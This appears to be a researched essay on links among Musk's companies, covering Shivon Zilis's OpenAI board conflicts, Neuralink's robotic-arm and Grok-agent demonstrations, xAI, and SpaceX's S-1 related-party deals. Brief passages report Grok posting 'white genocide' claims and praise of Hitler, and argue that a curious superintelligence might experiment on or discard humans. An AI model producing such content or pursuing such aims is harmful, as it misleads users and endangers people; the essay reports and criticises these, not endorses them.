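Zilis voted for multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023. The 2023 deal brought OpenAI $10 billion and gave Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk told the jury that this was when his former partners "stole the charity". Zilis, his close associate, was one of the directors who approved the deal. She said her view of OpenAI changed afterwards, because of Musk's criticism of the investment and because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped restore Altman after the board dismissed him in November 2023.

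By then she had left the board. In 2023, as Musk prepared xAI, she texted a friend that she had to resign because word of his plans had spread. She wrote that the father of her children was going to compete with OpenAI and hire from it, and that there was "nothing to be done". Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* that she was "bummed" about leaving, and that the friend thought Musk should put her on the board of "the new thing" instead.

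### Was she Musk's informant?

OpenAI's lawyers presented Zilis as an ally of Musk who carried out his wishes from inside the company. She denied this and testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with him once she joined the board. She answered "Certainly not" when asked whether passing him information was part of her job while she was a director.

The messages about keeping information flowing all date from before she became a director. They show that she informed Musk about OpenAI in 2018, but not that she was still doing so in 2021. Her Microsoft votes are some evidence that she was not acting for him. Musk had complained publicly in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, so one might expect a director acting on his behalf to oppose giving Microsoft more. But he may have left the matter to her, or not cared enough to intervene.

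Lopatto does not believe Zilis, and argues that she must have known about xAI, given how much time Musk spent with her and their children, and must have told him about the Microsoft deals. The inference about xAI is stronger, because Zilis's text says that Musk's effort had "become well-known", which suggests she had heard of it before then. In her deposition she gave a different impression, saying that when Altman phoned to say he had heard Musk was starting a competitor, she replied that, if so, it was time to resign. At trial she no longer remembered the call.

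If she did know earlier, her failing was not telling OpenAI about a competitor that planned to hire its staff. That is a different breach from leaking OpenAI's secrets to Musk, and there is better evidence for it. But the texts do not show how long she had known, and she did resign. Asked about divided loyalties, she said she "had an allegiance to the best outcome of AI for humanity". This is close to OpenAI's own mission, but it avoids the question, because a director who sincerely believed that Musk's company would serve humanity better would still owe her loyalty to OpenAI.

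In November 2024 Zilis became a plaintiff against OpenAI alongside Musk and xAI, with the same lawyer. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) she sued "derivatively", meaning on behalf of OpenAI itself, even though her co-plaintiff xAI competes with it. The claims included breach of fiduciary duty and self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders. According to Candid.Technology, the plaintiffs said she had repeatedly raised concerns about OpenAI's deals. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the request for an order against self-dealing because neither Zilis nor Musk was still involved in OpenAI. Zilis withdrew before the trial.

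Zilis's conflict came from Musk's plans for Tesla and later xAI, not from Neuralink. Neuralink did not compete with OpenAI in building AI, and the accounts of her testimony describe no joint project between the two during the years when she worked for both.

### Birchall and Teller

Jared Birchall, a financial manager, has been involved in nearly every company discussed here. Kahn and Vanian found in *Neuralink's leader suddenly departed last year* (2022) that Neuralink listed him as chief executive, chief financial officer and president when it registered as a business in 2016. He also signed its correspondence with officials about animal research in San Francisco. But former employees said that Musk made the major decisions and that Max Hodak, who also had the title of president, ran the company day to day.

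Birchall's titles helped Neuralink appear more separate from Musk on paper than it was in practice. In September 2018, Neuralink's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Musk had "no executive or management role at Neuralink". They wanted to exempt the company from terms of Musk's settlement with the regulator over his misleading tweets about Tesla, and the regulator agreed the next month.

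Birchall did similar work on the OpenAI side. He handled Musk's donations, and on 15 September 2017 he registered a Delaware company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. This was two days after Musk's email about the board and five days before Musk's partners objected. OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims that Birchall registered the company on Musk's instructions, as a first step towards the for-profit company that Musk wanted to control.

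Birchall was still a Neuralink officer in 2025. Beltran lists him as its chief financial officer, and Quartz reported that Neuralink named him as its official contact in a government filing that April. At the trial he also testified about the $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI that Musk and other investors made in February 2025. "Sam Altman was on both sides of the table," he said, according to AIChief. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* reported that OpenAI's lawyer asked the judge to strike his testimony about the bid because he knew about it only through lawyers.

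Sam Teller, another of Musk's aides, played a smaller role. Zilis sent him accounts of her conversations with OpenAI's founders during the 2017 negotiations and after Musk left the board. At one point Musk seems to have suggested that Teller, Birchall and Zilis become OpenAI directors, which would have given Musk control of the nonprofit. Zilis told Teller that she had not mentioned the idea to the OpenAI team.

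### Managers and researchers

Zilis, Birchall and Teller looked after Musk's interests, his money and his communications. None of them designed implants or trained AI models. Managers like them can move staff, funds and information between companies, but their presence isn't evidence that the companies shared technology. Researchers who worked at more than one of the companies would be better evidence of that.

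The known moves by researchers were from OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy moved in 2017, and afterwards Musk asked for a list of OpenAI's best people to recruit. OpenAI says his later recruiting attempts failed. Beltran names no researcher who moved between Neuralink and Tesla or xAI, and neither do Kahn and Vanian.

Neuralink's founding team may help explain this. Musk recruited eight co-founders with backgrounds in fields such as implantable sensors, brain-inspired chips, robotics and neurosurgery. Some of that expertise might suit Tesla's robot, but most of it has little to do with building a chatbot. By early 2025 only one of the eight, Dongjin Seo, was still at Neuralink. Hodak left in 2021 and founded a competing brain-computer interface company rather than joining another of Musk's companies.

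## Tesla and xAI: self-driving, Grok and money between the companies

Tesla has put xAI's Grok in its cars, and xAI buys Tesla's batteries. Neuralink has weaker links to both companies, and most of those links are still plans or prototypes.

### Tesla's AI work

Tesla's driving software uses neural networks to turn video from cameras around the car into steering, braking and acceleration. Tesla trains the networks partly on footage from customers' cars and designs its own chips to run them on board. It takes a similar approach with Optimus, a humanoid robot announced by Musk in 2021 that has to walk and handle objects.

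Musk has changed his account of how Tesla's AI work affects AI safety. In 2018 he wanted Tesla to be the counterweight to Google. When he announced the Optimus robot, he said Tesla would build it so that a person could outrun and probably overpower it. In 2022 he said it was important that a public company was making the robot, because shareholders could fire him if he went crazy. In January 2024 he posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25 per cent of the votes, and that otherwise he would prefer to build products elsewhere.

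Musk said that 25 per cent would give him influence while still allowing others to overrule him. He had named the same share of board votes as his minimum at OpenAI in 2017. But the two safeguards conflict, because every vote Musk gains makes it harder for shareholders to fire him.

At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that Tesla was not working on AGI, although he had recently posted a message suggesting that it was. His testimony fits Tesla's products better than the post does, and it agrees with Zilis's evidence that Tesla's planned AGI laboratory never got going. A car has to understand roads and very little else. Optimus is a less clear case, because a robot that could do any household job on request would need fairly general intelligence. Musk also had a reason to say that Tesla was not working on AGI. Tesla shareholders sued him in 2024, alleging that he had founded xAI in competition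 with Tesla's own AI work, and their complaint is weaker if Tesla was never pursuing AGI.

### Robot limbs

On a Tesla earnings call in July 2023, Musk proposed giving amputees a Neuralink implant and arms or legs from Tesla's Optimus robot. He thought this might cost about $60,000. Fortune (2024) also reported that he wanted the implant to control prosthetic limbs made with Tesla's expertise. This is technically the most natural link between the two companies, because the implant already reads the part of the brain that directs movement.

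Neuralink has demonstrated a simpler version in the CONVOY study (Control of Assistive Devices via BCI Technology), which Teslarati described as a test of whether people can operate assistive robots through the implant. The first participant was Alex, a man with a spinal cord injury who was the second person to receive the implant. He controls a robotic arm with his thoughts, according to Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*. By April 2026, a paralysed father could use such an arm well enough to gesture again, according to Tesla North's *Neuralink Patients Describe Brain Implant as “Life-Changing” in New Video* (2026).

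Alex's robotic arm is a separate machine that does things for him. A replacement limb would also have to attach to the body, bear loads and ideally provide a sense of touch. CONVOY shows that the implant can control a robot, which makes that part of Musk's proposal credible. Any robot maker could supply the limb. The result would be a better prosthesis, but it would have no obvious effect on whether AI stays under human control.

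### xAI and the curious machine

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. When he launched the company publicly that July, he said he would stop the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He distrusted Google and OpenAI, and accused AI developers of training chatbots to be politically correct instead of truthful.

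In a television interview in April, he had described his alternative as an AI that sought the truth above all. He said it would try to understand the universe and would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of it. This argument assumes that a curious AI would protect what interests it. At the launch, he spoke of making the AI "maximally curious".

People often don't protect what interests them. Biologists find fruit flies very interesting, and they breed them by the million, alter their genes and kill them. A curious AI might likewise keep a few people to experiment on, or decide that it could learn more by using the Earth's resources for something else. A truth-seeking AI might not help people either, because it can know exactly what they want without wanting to provide it.

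A better argument for truthfulness than Musk's is that people could stop an AI before it did harm if it reliably told them what it was planning. But that requires honesty towards people, which a developer would have to train and test for separately from curiosity about the universe.

xAI has also had trouble controlling what Grok writes. In May 2025 the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July it produced posts praising Hitler, for which xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update. These were failures of a chatbot, and they say little about how a superintelligence would treat humanity. They do show how quickly a change by someone at the company can alter what Grok tells its users.

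xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must consider alongside profit. It dropped that status in 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. So the "safety risk" he conceded in court applied to a company that had already given up a modest legal safeguard. His answer, that xAI had never been a charity, meets the accusation of hypocrisy about donations. It doesn't reduce the risk.

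### Bradford Smith's replies

In spring 2025, Bradford Smith, the trial participant with ALS and the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, used Grok to draft replies to strangers' questions on X, the social network Musk owns. Some readers thought the replies sounded like a chatbot's. Smith told MIT Technology Review that he had given Grok text of his own and asked it to write full answers. He said he was responsible for the content.

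Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* also raised the possibility that Musk was influencing what Smith seemed to say, since Musk controlled the company that made Smith's implant, the company that made the chatbot, and the network on which the replies appeared. Futurism presented no evidence that he was. Smith also communicated at length in other ways, editing videos on his laptop by moving the cursor with his thoughts and narrating them in an AI-generated voice.

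The same question of authorship arises for anyone who lets a chatbot write their letters. It is harder in Smith's case because writing every word himself takes so long that he has a strong reason to accept a draft that is nearly right. If a chatbot offers four finished replies and the user picks one, the choice conveys two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers, however long the reply is. The rest comes from the chatbot. Smith contributed more than this, because he supplied text and could reject the result, but the gap between what a person sends and what readers receive grows with every sentence the AI adds. Jiang distinguishes between detecting a thought and having its owner endorse it, and by the same reasoning a reply is Smith's to the extent that he checked it and meant it.

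The doubt about Musk's influence would be easier to dismiss if Neuralink's patients could choose among chatbots, and no technical obstacle prevents this. Synchron, a rival implant maker, used OpenAI's models to build a chat feature for its own patients, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

### Summoning Grok by thought

In the autumn of 2026, Neuralink connected Grok more directly to an implant. The participant, Kenneth Shock, has had ALS for seven years and belongs to VOICE, a study of whether the device can help people who have lost their speech communicate again. Several engineers moved into his home for 72 hours and built eight prototype features, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese account of the visit. One feature let him start a Grok agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer by itself.

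It worked in this order:

1. Shock imagines saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task. The implant's electrodes pick up activity in areas of his brain involved in speech.
2. Software recognises that he is trying to speak and switches on the decoder. Previously he had to press a button to start and another to stop, which is a serious obstacle for someone who can barely move.
3. The decoder matches the signals to phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish one word from another, and assembles them into words, as ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control* explains.
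4. The opening phrase wakes Grok, which receives the task.
5. Grok works out the necessary steps and carries them out on the computer. In the demonstration it opened YouTube.

The third step took the most preparation. Engineers had trained the decoder by having Shock speak sentences aloud, then mouth them silently, then only imagine them, according to Particle.news' *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient*. During the visit, they also showed him a live display of the strength and location of his brain signals, so he could try different ways of imagining speech and see which produced the clearest activity.

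The Euronews headline *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026), which translates as "Elon Musk's brain-chip company Neuralink connected the human brain to Grok", overstates Grok's role. Grok received the request only after the difficult work of decoding speech from the brain was done, and another company's agent could have taken the same request.

Neuralink called the feature an early demonstration of how people will work with AI directly, according to Губайловский in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*. *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (Гоменюк, 2026) describes a prototype from a three-day hackathon, which Neuralink tested successfully on one patient and announced on X. That test shows that the system can work, but not how often it gets a request wrong, which matters when the software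 goes on to act without further instructions.

Shock's request falls well short of symbiosis as Musk describes it, which Fortune has reported includes sending information from the computer back into the brain. The request travelled one way, and Shock could follow the result on a screen like anyone else. Decoded speech is also no faster than ordinary speech. Casey Harrell used one of the best-documented speech implants, from the academic consortium BrainGate, for more than 3,800 hours over two years. Губайловский gives his speed as 56 words a minute, about a third of the pace of a spoken presentation.

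凤凰网 argues that an agent lets the implant achieve far more without extra electrodes. A person moving a cursor may need dozens or hundreds of small actions to finish a task and has to watch throughout, whereas an agent needs only one sentence. This is true, and it is a good reason to give agents to people with paralysis. But it undermines Musk's case for a faster link. The words "open YouTube" carry perhaps a dozen bits, and Grok fills in the rest. As agents get better at acting on short requests, people gain less by sending longer ones, and more depends on whether the agent understands the request and follows it. Those are problems for the company that makes the AI, and a better implant can't solve them.

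So Shock was using an ordinary AI agent with a new kind of input, and the input was what he valued. Another of the eight prototypes fed his decoded speech into an iPhone call in a synthetic voice. He used it to call his wife, whom he had courted over the phone years earlier, and they were soon teasing each other. He also ordered a coffee in a café through a phone app called Bloom. Harrell returned to full-time work with BrainGate's device. He can rate and correct each statement with a cursor, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*.

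### Money between the companies

On 20 May 2026, two days after Musk lost his case against OpenAI, SpaceX published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing made the financial ties among Musk's companies much clearer. It covered xAI as well, because SpaceX had bought xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI had bought X on 28 March 2025 (*SpaceX Files Its S-1*, 2026). Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that SpaceX planned to focus on data centres in orbit.

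xAI gained a richer parent. SpaceX as a whole lost almost $5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, and its AI division alone lost more than $6 billion. Its rockets and satellite internet service are therefore helping to pay for Grok.

A public company must disclose related-party transactions, which are deals with its directors, executives or major shareholders, or with businesses in which they have a stake. The table lists the main ones involving Tesla and xAI.

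| Who pays | Who receives | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | xAI | $2 billion | Investment in xAI's shares |
| xAI | Tesla | $506 million in 2025 | Mainly Megapacks, large batteries for its data centres |
| SpaceX | Tesla | $144 million in 2025 | Mainly Cybertrucks, Tesla's electric pickups |
| xAI subsidiaries | Valor Equity Partners | More than $20 billion in lease obligations | AI computing equipment |

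Tesla's investment in xAI became a stake in SpaceX when SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares. SpaceX's purchases from Tesla are small compared with Tesla's 2025 revenue of about $95 billion, but they matter more for particular products. SpaceX bought only $4 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). In 2025 it spent $131 million on Cybertrucks, which may have accounted for 6 to 9 per cent of all Cybertruck sales. Tesla's shareholders would want to know how many of those trucks an independent customer would have bought.

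The largest sum in the table involves Valor, not Tesla or Neuralink. Valor is an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, according to The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026). SpaceX treated some of the leases as "failed sale-leasebacks". In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. If the deal doesn't meet the accounting test for a sale, the equipment stays on the company's books and the cash it received counts as borrowing.

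Musk's plans for joint work between Tesla and SpaceX include Terafab, a chip-making project that also involves Intel, and Macrohard, which is meant to produce AI agents that do the work of a software company. According to Electrek, SpaceX described both as being in "very early stages", with no agreement yet on money or on who would own the resulting technology.

Neuralink barely appears in the S-1. Hawkins, the transportation editor of The Verge, searched the filing and found three mentions of Neuralink, compared with 356 of xAI and 87 of Tesla. The Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business, came up seven times and Optimus once. Word counts are a crude measure, but Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) also omits Neuralink from the network of commercial arrangements it describes between SpaceX, Tesla, xAI and X.

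That is good evidence that Neuralink did little business with SpaceX or xAI before May 2026. It is weaker evidence about Neuralink and Tesla, because SpaceX's accounts would not include a deal between those two, and Neuralink is private and publishes no accounts. Shock's demonstration came five months later, too late for the S-1 to cover any agreement behind it.

### Competing with himself

In a warning to investors about Musk's other commitments, SpaceX lists his post at Tesla and his involvement in Neuralink and the Boring Company. It also cautions that Musk and his other businesses "may now, or in the future, directly or indirectly, compete with us" for investments and business opportunities.

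In 2024 it emerged that Musk had sent X and xAI thousands of Nvidia AI chips originally meant for Tesla. He said Tesla had nowhere to switch them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. This may well have been a sensible use of scarce chips, but Musk was deciding for both the company that gave them up and the companies that received them. SpaceX has warned investors that such conflicts of interest can arise, but investors must trust Musk, or a board on which he has great influence, to settle them fairly.

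A merger would remove some of the conflicts by putting the companies under one set of shareholders. SpaceX amended the S-1 for a second time on 3 June, according to its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a supplementary document for investors. Fortune (2026) reported that the amended filing included a new sentence saying SpaceX might issue "a significant amount of equity" for future transactions. SpaceX did not name a target there, but some Wall Street observers took the sentence as a hint that it would buy Tesla. A company about to list its shares has many other reasons to keep open the option of issuing equity for transactions.
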